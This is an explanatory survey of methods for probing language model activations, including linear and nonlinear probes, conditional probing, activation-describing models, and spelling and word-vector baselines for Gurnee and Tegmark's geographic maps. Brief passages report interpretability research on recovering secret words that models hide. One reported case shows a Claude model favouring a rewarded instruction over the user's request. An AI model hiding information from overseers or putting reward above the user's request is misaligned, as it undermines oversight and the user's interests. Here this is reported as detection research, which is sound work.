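Usable information can fall while mutual information stays the same. Suppose that four equally common cities lie at latitudes 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°, and that a one-component activation a has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for them. A linear probe predicts 20a and reaches an R² of 1. Suppose the next layer then scrambles the values, so that the same cities have 1, 3, 0 and 2. Each value still identifies one city, so the mutual information stays at 2 bits. But the new values have zero correlation with latitude, so the best linear probe predicts the mean, 30°, for every city, and its R² is 0.

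An MLP probe with three hidden units can still recover all four latitudes:

ŷ = 40 − 40 ReLU(a) + 100 ReLU(a − 1) − 100 ReLU(a − 2)

A later layer that undid the scrambling would raise the usable information for linear probes from zero back to its maximum. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the whole message from the encrypted text, but anyone else would learn almost nothing from it. Some reversible changes, such as rotating the activations, don't affect the information usable by a linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

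Usable information is also easier to estimate when the family is small. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for linear probes whose weights have a total size of at most 1. If activations and labels are scaled to a length of at most 1, N examples give an estimate that is off by no more than

(5.84 / √(4N)) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ)))

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. For the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset and δ = 0.05, this is 0.16, when the largest possible value is 0.5. For the 45 cities in Wu and colleagues' replication it is 4.7, which guarantees nothing. The number of components doesn't appear in the formula. The limit on the size of the weights does the work, much as a ridge penalty does.

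### Conditional probing

Researchers often compare a probe on activations with a probe on a simpler baseline, such as static word embeddings, by subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can hide what the activations add. Suppose that a place's latitude is the average for its country plus a local offset, and that the averages account for 90% of the variance. If the baseline contains only the averages and the activations contain only the offsets, their R² values are 0.90 and 0.10. Subtraction then gives −0.80, even though the activations contain exactly what the baseline lacks.

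The quantity of interest is the usable information that the activation Z adds for someone who already has the baseline B:

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, Z)

To estimate it, Hewitt and colleagues train two probes. One takes the baseline vector followed by the activation, and the other takes the baseline vector followed by zeros:

score([B; Z]) − score([B; 0])

If the score is the negative average log loss in bits, the first term estimates −H_V(Y|B, Z) and the second estimates −H_V(Y|B), so their difference estimates the required quantity. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. In the R² example, the difference is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10.

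They used this method to settle a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open about ELMo, whose second layer seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than its first. When they simply subtracted the word vectors' score, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap reflected information that the word vectors already contained. Information about parts of speech also seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, but conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors faded. The method made no difference for the names of people and organisations, or for sentiment.

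Hewitt and colleagues also answer the argument from mutual information. If someone replaced each possible sentence with a unique number, the numbers would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors do, but BERT's vectors are more useful. They therefore conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and they deliberately don't say which family is correct. Unlike description length, usable information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs to learn.

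### Probes that mirror part of the network

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose choosing the probe family to match the network, so that the probe has the same form as the component that receives the activations. The probe's score then estimates how much information that component could extract.

They applied the principle to attention heads, the units that bring information from one token to another. A head compares the activations rᵢ and rⱼ of two words using two matrices, K and Q:

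αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ)

It then converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe does the same with new matrices, trained so that the weights link each word to the one it depends on grammatically. To score a complete sentence tree, the probe multiplies the weights of the links in the tree and divides by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

English sentences had an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their tree structure. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's, but far less from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe, with K and Q forced to be equal as in some earlier work, extracted only 23 bits, so the restriction had led researchers to underestimate what a head could extract. But when Pimentel and colleagues examined the weights that BERT's own heads compute, none closely resembled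 a sentence tree, so a head may use far less of this information than it could.

For places, this principle doesn't always favour small probes. Attention heads and the final step that scores possible next tokens both begin with weighted sums of the activation, so a linear probe is a reasonable match for either. But the nonlinear network in each layer of Llama-2-7B has about 11,000 hidden units, some forty times as many as Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP probe. A probe of that form would have about 45 million weights leading into its hidden layer and fewer than 40,000 places to learn from, whereas the network itself was trained on trillions of tokens. A probe that matches the form of the component may therefore be impossible to train well on the available labels.

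### What the Othello probes show

Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, is the best-known case in which linear and nonlinear probes disagreed. Researchers raised the linear probes' accuracy from 62–75% to 99% by labelling the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

Usable information measures the effect of changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "theirs". A disc's colour is the product of two variables, each coded as +1 or −1: s, which marks the disc as the current player's or the opponent's, and t, which marks whose turn it is. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common and that the activations contain both variables. The activations then have 1 bit of mutual information with the colour. But the colour is uncorrelated with s and with t, so the best linear probe always gives black and white a probability of 50% each, and the usable information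 is 0 bits. For the same network, the usable information is 1 bit when the labels are "mine" and "theirs".

The old linear scores fit this account. After m moves there are m + 4 discs on the 64 squares, so an average of about 54% of squares are occupied over a full 60-move game. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would classify about 73% of squares correctly.

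When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, the activations contain information about the chosen labels in a form that weighted sums miss. The network may still store its own variables linearly, because the labels may be nonlinear functions of those variables. The gap also doesn't show that the MLP probe worked out the state of the board, since in this account the probe only had to multiply two variables that were already in the activations.

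Researchers can test for this by holding the suspected variable fixed. On black's turns t is always 1, so the colour equals s, and on white's turns it equals −s. Two linear probes, one for each player's turns, should therefore succeed where a single probe fails. Conditional probing with linear probes would miss the effect even with t added to the input as a baseline, because a linear probe can only add t to the other components, and it would need to multiply each of them by t.

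A researcher who tries enough definitions of the labels may find one that suits the probe by chance. This risk is small with Othello because the new labels are simple, there are few alternatives of the same kind, and 99% accuracy is far above what a lucky choice could produce. The risk becomes serious when researchers let an algorithm search through nonlinear descriptions of the activations.

### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

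Interventions test what the network does with its activations. Sutter and colleagues show that these tests still face the problem of probe capacity if the researcher also trains a powerful map to decide what to change.

*Causal abstraction* is a method of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, then runs the network on two inputs. In one run, they replace the part of the activation thought to hold a variable with the same part from the other run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

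A variable may be spread over many components, so the researcher first trains an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher then swaps some of these coordinates, converts the result back to an ordinary activation with φ⁻¹, and lets the network continue. Most studies restrict φ to linear maps such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

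Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct, the same assumption as in the argument about mutual information. For every possible output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must have enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

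Roughly, the proof works because an activation that identifies its input also determines the value of any variable the algorithm would compute for that input. The map φ can therefore write this value into the coordinates reserved for it, even if the network never computes the variable. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new coordinates to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

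The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. In one, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal exactly when the last two were. An algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer less well with linear maps, but fitted every layer almost perfectly with nonlinear maps. The apparent discovery about where the network checked each pair therefore disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy. An algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the nonlinear maps had too little capacity for it.

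The other main experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet with nonlinear maps, an algorithm based on the order of the names fitted models of every size, and fitted them perfectly when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy from the start. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's ability during training much more closely.

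Nonlinear maps can still be useful despite this result. The map in the proof is a case of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. The trained maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when whole groups of names were kept out of the training data, so testing only with familiar names would have hidden this failure. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they can't formally justify the preference.

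### Language models that describe activations

The largest probes in use are language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to read a target model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. They used about a million training examples, and their models included Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned model usually starts as a copy of the target.

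Such a probe has a problem that an ordinary MLP probe doesn't, because it contains geographic knowledge before anyone trains it. If an activation preserves the name "Lyon", the describer can recover the name, a step researchers call *text inversion*, and then supply the latitude from its own knowledge. Its answer would be correct even if the target model had never learned where Lyon is.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether describers need the activations. They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A trained describer based on Llama-3.1-8B was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the ordinary model, which saw only the text and the question. For Ministral-8B, the describer scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct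 the input text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which beat the describer on four of the six kinds of question, mostly by small margins.

These results show only that the questions can't distinguish the two explanations. The describer may still have used the activations. To separate the explanations, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about invented people and kept those facts from the describer. When the facts matched the stereotypes attached to a name, the describer named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely fictional names and attributes, the describer scored zero on every question.

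The zeros may have occurred because the facts were hard for any probe to find. In a related test with up to ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught the fictional facts to the describer and not to the target, is more informative. A faithful describer's output should not have contained those facts, but the describer gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts, so teaching them to the target made no visible difference.

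In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) changed the target's state while keeping the nearby text the same. They took 54 short pieces of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both a complete maths problem and one missing a crucial fact. The target's activations can differ between the two because attention brings in information from the earlier text. The describer gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another test, they asked about topics that Qwen's developers had trained it to avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The describer sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

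There is also evidence that describers use more than the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, too weak to change its writing noticeably. The describer detected the change, but a language model reading only the output did not. Karvonen and colleagues report that their describers recovered facts that fine-tuning had added to a model and that didn't appear in the input, although the describers had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describers stated a secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text of models trained to hint at the word without saying it. This evidence is weaker because a describer that recovered the hints could have guessed the word.

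Better training has helped somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wrote training questions that asked about the later part of a model's reasoning and were hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark, adjusted for guessing, from 0.24 to 0.44. They also found that some earlier failures came from describers that answered "No" by default. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, a describer's answers were 50% accurate, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. Describers still often make false statements, though asking repeatedly helps to filter them out. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. At least eight of ten answers agreed on only 19% of the items, but 94% of those were right. On a set of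 narrower tasks, extra training never made the describers outperform simple linear probes.

A describer's failure to report something is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained several describers in the same way and varied only the model that supplied the activations. According to the forum post of the same title, a describer trained on activations from a model with a hidden word was very poor at recovering that particular word. It had apparently learned in training to overlook it.

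*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstruction score has the same form as R², with the activation as the target, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

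A high score doesn't rule out text inversion, because the second model starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers and could reconstruct the activation well from a description that simply repeated the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more broadly that a description can contain enough to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made many false claims about the input, especially about specific details. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

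The better evidence comes from interventions. In one description of an activation, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", reconstructed the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. Claude Opus 4.6 had been giving even numbers, which its instructions rewarded, although the user had asked for an odd one. After the change it gave odd numbers more often, and a change in a random direction had less effect. The description must therefore have contained something about the reward that affected the model's answer.

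Li and colleagues' use of invented people could be adapted into a direct test for geography. A researcher could teach a target model the locations of invented towns without teaching them to the describer, then ask the describer where each town is. A linear probe trained on some of the towns and tested on others would help show whether the target's activations contain the locations. If the probe found the locations and the describer didn't, the describer's correct answers about real cities would probably come more from its own knowledge than from the target's.

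## How much the words alone reveal

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. Marcus argued that a model of the world has to support reasoning about new questions, and that correlating the positions of cities with what people write about them is "no substitute for a map". Discovering that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas doesn't require a large language model. Researchers had already recovered geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods, and Marcus doubted that language models did it any better.

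Marcus also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked whether the model uses the positions. Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis bet that if someone asks the model how far one of these cities is from another, the answer doesn't depend on the misplaced position.

The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because the probe may have put them there. Suppose an activation is equally compatible with Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint, at about 47° north and 35.5° west, in the open ocean. But researchers can test the main objection directly by training a probe on something much simpler than a language model's activations, such as the letters of a name or a table of word associations. If that probe does just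 as well, the original score is no evidence that the language model added anything.

### Maps from word counts

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) mapped fifty large US cities using text from three newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector for every word. They measured the similarity between each pair of cities' vectors, then used a scaling program to place cities with similar vectors close together on a plane. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

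These correlations are weak, since even 0.53 corresponds to an R² of only 0.28. But the method had almost no capacity to learn geography from labels, because it used the true coordinates only to shift, turn and stretch the finished map to fit the real one. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out that text alone gave only relative positions, so it couldn't distinguish a map from one with north and south reversed. A probe gets this information from its labels.

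Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers. They then tried a method closer to a trained probe, using 1,283 other places with known coordinates. For each of the fifty cities, they found the places most strongly associated with it in short stretches of web text, dropped any that were far from the rest, and averaged the coordinates of the remaining places. The correlation between these averages and the cities' true positions was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many places they used.

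*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) came closest to modern probing. It used ridge regression to predict cities' positions on a globe from static word embeddings, training on 124 cities and testing on 316. The median error was 1,159 km with vectors from latent semantic analysis and 1,429 km with fastText, compared with about 10,400 km for random vectors. Many of the worst errors came from names with a more famous meaning. The vector for Kobe mostly reflected the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and the vector for Bismarck mostly reflected the German chancellor.

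Unlike these studies, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared word embeddings with language models. It used 3,527 cities and found no significant advantage for the language models. A linear probe on Word2Vec embeddings reduced the error by 50% compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. For the five language models, the reduction ranged from 36% with GPT-2 to 56% with the larger version of BERT. With MLP probes, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 67%.

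Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier work on word statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also noted that the largest language model in the Rome comparison had 345 million parameters, while the largest Llama-2 has about 200 times as many. These objections were reasonable, but Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test static embeddings on their own datasets, which were much larger. Two studies from 2026 provide simple baselines for those datasets.

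### Floors, ceilings and headroom

An R² of 0.6 means little unless one knows what score is possible without the language model. In October 2026 Garg proposed comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the best R² available from a declared simple description of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best R² available from the full input:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T)

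T is the target, such as latitude, O is the simple description and I is the full input. Var(T|O) is the variance of the target among inputs that share the same description, and E averages it over all descriptions. The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalised score U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling, and it is negative for a probe that scores below the floor.

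Garg first tried this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task whose ceiling and floor can be calculated exactly. On a noisier kind of data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, and U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The probe scored lower because the noisier data contained less information about the target, not because the representation got worse.

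Nobody can calculate these reference points for place names, so Garg estimated the floor from spelling. The simple description counts every fragment of two to four characters in the name. "Oslo", for example, contains Os, sl, lo, Osl, slo and Oslo. Garg trained several kinds of decoder on the counts, chose the best one on validation data, and scored it on the same test names used for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes.

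This estimate departs from the strict definition of the floor. The fragments of a name nearly always identify the name, so with unlimited knowledge the floor would be almost as high as the ceiling. Garg measured how much a decoder can learn about location from the spelling of the training names alone. This is a kind of usable information, and it depends on the decoders and the amount of training data.

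The probes in the comparison also differ. Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores come from ridge regression, while Garg's decoders also included an MLP and gradient boosting, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees. This makes the test harder for the language model, because the spelling baseline is credited with the best score from several decoders.

### What the spelling of a name reveals

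Spelling reveals a lot about most of Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets. The table gives Garg's floors with 95% confidence intervals, the published scores of the linear probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, and U with the ceiling set to 1:

| Dataset | 7B score | 70B score | Floor | 7B U | 70B U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
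| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For world places and the 70B model, the calculation is

U = (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

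Spelling alone could account for about two-thirds of the raw score, but the probe recovers 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained. This is good evidence that the activations contain knowledge about places that isn't in their names.

Part of the floor comes from how Gurnee and Tegmark wrote the names. About a quarter of the world place names originally ended in a state or province, and the rewritten names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", still contain it. A decoder trained on a few other names containing "Iowa's" can locate this one quite well.

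The New York scores don't support the claim that Llama-2 has a map of the city. A decoder given only the spelling of the names scores 0.33, which is higher than the 7B model's score, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the confidence interval of the spelling score. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which can help locate the place. Manhattan's numbered streets run in order from south to north, so a decoder can learn roughly where 125th Street is from names containing other street numbers.

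Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively well on New York, and suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. But the whole increase from 0.22 to 0.36 is within the range that spelling can explain. Larger models may just make better use of the boroughs and numbers in the names.

These scores don't show that the models lack a map of New York, either. An activation could contain some knowledge of the city but lose some information about the spelling, and these effects would partly cancel in the comparison. Conditional probing, with the fragments as the baseline, would avoid this problem.

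The values of U are uncertain because the ceiling and the floor are both uncertain. Setting the ceiling to 1 assumes that someone with perfect knowledge could place every name exactly, which is impossible if two places share a name. This assumption lowers U for any probe that scores above the floor. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.97, U for the 70B model would be 0.84 instead of 0.77. Underestimating the floor raises U. If a better decoder could reach 0.70 from spelling, U for the same model would fall to 0.70. Garg therefore treats U as approximate and compares the raw score with the floor when the two are close.

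The 7B model's probes have an R² of 0.79 both for the death dates of historical figures and for the release dates of songs, films and books. Taking the floors into account gives a U of 0.46 for the historical figures but 0.75 for the works. Names go in and out of fashion and differ between cultures, so the spelling of a person's name is a good clue to when they lived.

The floor for songs, films and books may be low partly because the data are divided by creator, which stops a decoder from dating one of a band's songs from another. Garg's interval for this floor is wide, but U for the 7B model stays between 0.71 and 0.78 throughout it. For headlines, the 7B model's probe recovers only about a fifth of the headroom. News stories name the politicians and events of their time, which would let a decoder estimate the date from the wording.

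Garg also calculated floors for the Othello network. Here the simple description records which player placed each disc and when, but ignores later flips. A decoder using only this information classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe on the network's activations got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, recovering 92% of the headroom. This strengthens the case for a linear board representation, since remembering where players put their discs can't explain the score.

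### Replacing activations with word vectors

Character fragments contain no knowledge from outside the probe's training data, so they can't test Marcus's suggestion that language models place cities by the words that tend to appear near them. Barenholtz tested this with static word embeddings trained on billions of words. Barenholtz represented each name in Gurnee and Tegmark's world and historical datasets by the average of its words' vectors, then trained ridge probes on these averages with the original training-test split.

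With widely used word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for places and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Word associations therefore account for much of what the probes recover, even though averaging the vectors discards word order.

Many of these associations aren't directly about geography. Barenholtz found that British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were among the words with vectors most similar to those of eastern places, while western places were closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". The strongest correlations between a single word's similarity and a coordinate were about 0.45, but a probe can combine hundreds of such weak clues.

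Language models still do considerably better, which Marcus had doubted. On the names that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B's R² is 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's, depending on the target. The number of probe weights doesn't explain the difference. Llama-2-7B's R² is still far above GloVe's 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude when the probe uses only the model's top 300 principal components, which matches the 300 dimensions of a GloVe vector.

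Most of the advantage comes from processing inside the model. Before the first layer, the vector for a name's last token contains no information about the earlier tokens, yet a probe on that vector alone reaches 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. The end of a name is apparently a strong clue to a place's location. Averaging the starting vectors of all the tokens raises these scores only to 0.53 and 0.60, so the later layers must account for the rest of the increase to 0.88.

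Garg's spelling floors make the word-vector results harder to interpret. Character fragments reach 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures, slightly more than any of the averaged vectors, although the two studies used different decoders and the word vectors didn't cover every name. So the success of averaged word vectors may not depend on word associations. The probe could be learning from its training labels where places with "Iowa's" in their names are, and using the vectors only to identify the words. One could test this by giving each word a random vector and averaging those instead. Any advantage of the real vectors would have to come from word associations.

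### Vectors for identified places and people

A word's vector mixes together everything the word refers to, which is why Konkol and colleagues' probe misplaced Kobe. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so the city of Kobe and Kobe Bryant have separate vectors. Training adjusts each article's vector to predict the articles it is linked with and the words around links to it.

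Entity vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. Barenholtz trained and tested all the probes in this comparison on those names only:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
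| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

By R², the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places and come close to Llama-2-7B on year of death, where the difference is too small to be statistically reliable. The gap in median error on places is larger. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions are within 758 km of the true place, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors, roughly the distance from Paris to Moscow. Pythia's median error is about half that of the entity vectors, although their R² values are nearly the same.

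The two measures disagree because R² depends on squared errors. One miss of 10,000 km adds as much to the total as sixteen misses of 2,500 km. Pythia must therefore place many names quite accurately and a few very badly, while the entity vectors place most names moderately well, so their maps can differ even when their R² is the same.

The scores also apply only to the easier names. When Barenholtz trained probes on all the places GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of about 0.90 on test places with an entity vector, but only about 0.70 on those without one. GloVe's scores were also lower on places without one. A language model's broader training text might help most with these places, or it might contain the least information about them. The entity vectors can't be used to test this because they don't cover these places.

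U depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For the latitude of places that have entity vectors, Llama-2-7B recovers 79% of the headroom above GloVe but only 48% of the headroom above the entity vectors. For year of death, the figures are 61% and 10%. The same activations can seem to add a lot or almost nothing to the simple description, so U is meaningful only when we state what that description contains.

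### What follows when a baseline does well

Each entity vector is already matched to a particular place or person, while Llama-2 has to determine from the string alone which one the name refers to. Comparing Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors with averages of its own word vectors, which come from the same corpus and training, gives some idea of how much this helps. R² is 0.13 to 0.18 higher with the entity vectors. Llama-2-7B does better than the entity vectors on places even without this help.

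The entity vectors also come from English Wikipedia, the source of the place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset. Every place in the comparison has its own article, and its vector draws on links as well as words. A village's article may link to its district and neighbouring villages, and these links come closer to describing its location than ordinary word associations do. Barenholtz accepts these limits and calls the result an existence proof. It shows that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the right place or person is known, but not that a language model gets its score in the same way.

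Barenholtz therefore also tested whether the language models contain the static vectors' information. Adding the GloVe vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly all the useful information in the GloVe vectors. Barenholtz then predicted the activations from static vectors with a linear map, subtracted the predictions, and trained new probes on what was left. For places, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting random directions that accounted for the same amount of variance barely changed R².

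This shows that the two kinds of vector share a lot of information about location, but it doesn't show that Llama-2's information consists of word associations. Suppose a model's activations contained the exact latitude of every place, and static vectors could predict latitude with an R² of 0.55. Subtracting the prediction would leave only the static vectors' errors, so the probe's R² would fall from 1 to 0.45 even though the original activations contained every latitude exactly. Any two representations related to latitude will overlap in this way, whatever their origin.

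A language model could also have a map that it built from word associations. Neighbouring places occur with similar words, and that alone can arrange their vectors geographically. If so, the contrast between "superficial statistics" and a map is partly false. Konkol and colleagues took the success of static embeddings as proof that the embeddings contain real knowledge of the world, whereas Barenholtz takes the same kind of success as a reason to doubt that decoding reveals a world model. They agree about what a probe can recover from word vectors but disagree about whether an arrangement that comes from word use should count as a representation of geography.

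The size of a language model's lead over the baseline can't settle that disagreement, because better word associations could also produce one. Barenholtz finds that much of Llama-2's advantage lies in putting names in the right country or century, which better associations would be expected to improve. A baseline that matches a language model's score doesn't show that the model lacks a map either, since two representations can earn the same score in different ways. Barenholtz suggests testing places whose described location conflicts with what their names and usual associations suggest. A sentence about Moscow, the town in Idaho, would be a simple case. A fixed word vector for "Moscow" would still point to Russia, while a model that had used the sentence to locate the town should have an activation that points to Idaho.

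## Held-out regions and interventions on the model

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that their probes might be detecting a separate marker for each country in the activations rather than a map. Testing on new place names from countries in the training data can't reveal this, so they also trained probes with whole countries left out.

### Country markers instead of a map

Suppose that a model's activations have one component for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A place in Norway has the activation (1, 0, 0), a place in Kenya (0, 1, 0) and a place in Chile (0, 0, 1). The training data contain two places from each country, with rounded latitudes: Oslo (60°) and Tromsø (70°), Kisumu (0°) and Mombasa (−4°), Santiago (−33°) and Punta Arenas (−53°). The best linear probe is

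ŷ = 65a₁ − 2a₂ − 43a₃

Each weight is the average latitude of a country's training places, so the probe predicts that average for every place in the country. The probe's R² on these six places is 0.98, even though nothing in the activations represents Kenya as lying between Norway and Chile.

The same shortcut works on the real data. Barenholtz predicted each test place's position from the average coordinates of its true country in the training data. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.88 of a probe on Llama-2-7B. A probe could therefore reach its full score using only country markers.

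Leaving a country out of the training data distinguishes the two explanations. A probe trained only on Norway and Chile cannot learn a weight for the Kenyan component. If it has a constant term and the smallest weights that fit the training data, it predicts 11°, the average of its four training latitudes, for every place in Kenya. But if the activations had a component proportional to latitude, the probe could learn the scale from Norway and Chile and place Kenya near the equator.

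### Leaving out countries, states and boroughs

Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without one country, state or New York borough at a time, then tested it on the missing region. They did the same with centuries, decades and years for the three datasets of dates. They measured *proximity error*, the share of all predictions that land closer to a place's true position than the place's own prediction. If the prediction for Nairobi lands 300 km from the city, and 7% of the dataset's predictions land closer to the city, the error is 0.07. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5. They chose this measure because a miss of 500 km matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

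In a second test, they left out one type of name at a time, such as natural landmarks. A latitude probe might otherwise combine one direction for the latitudes of cities with an unrelated one for the latitudes of lakes. These are the average errors for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2:

| Dataset | Region or period | Error with it in training | Error with it left out | Error with type in training | Error with type left out |
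|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
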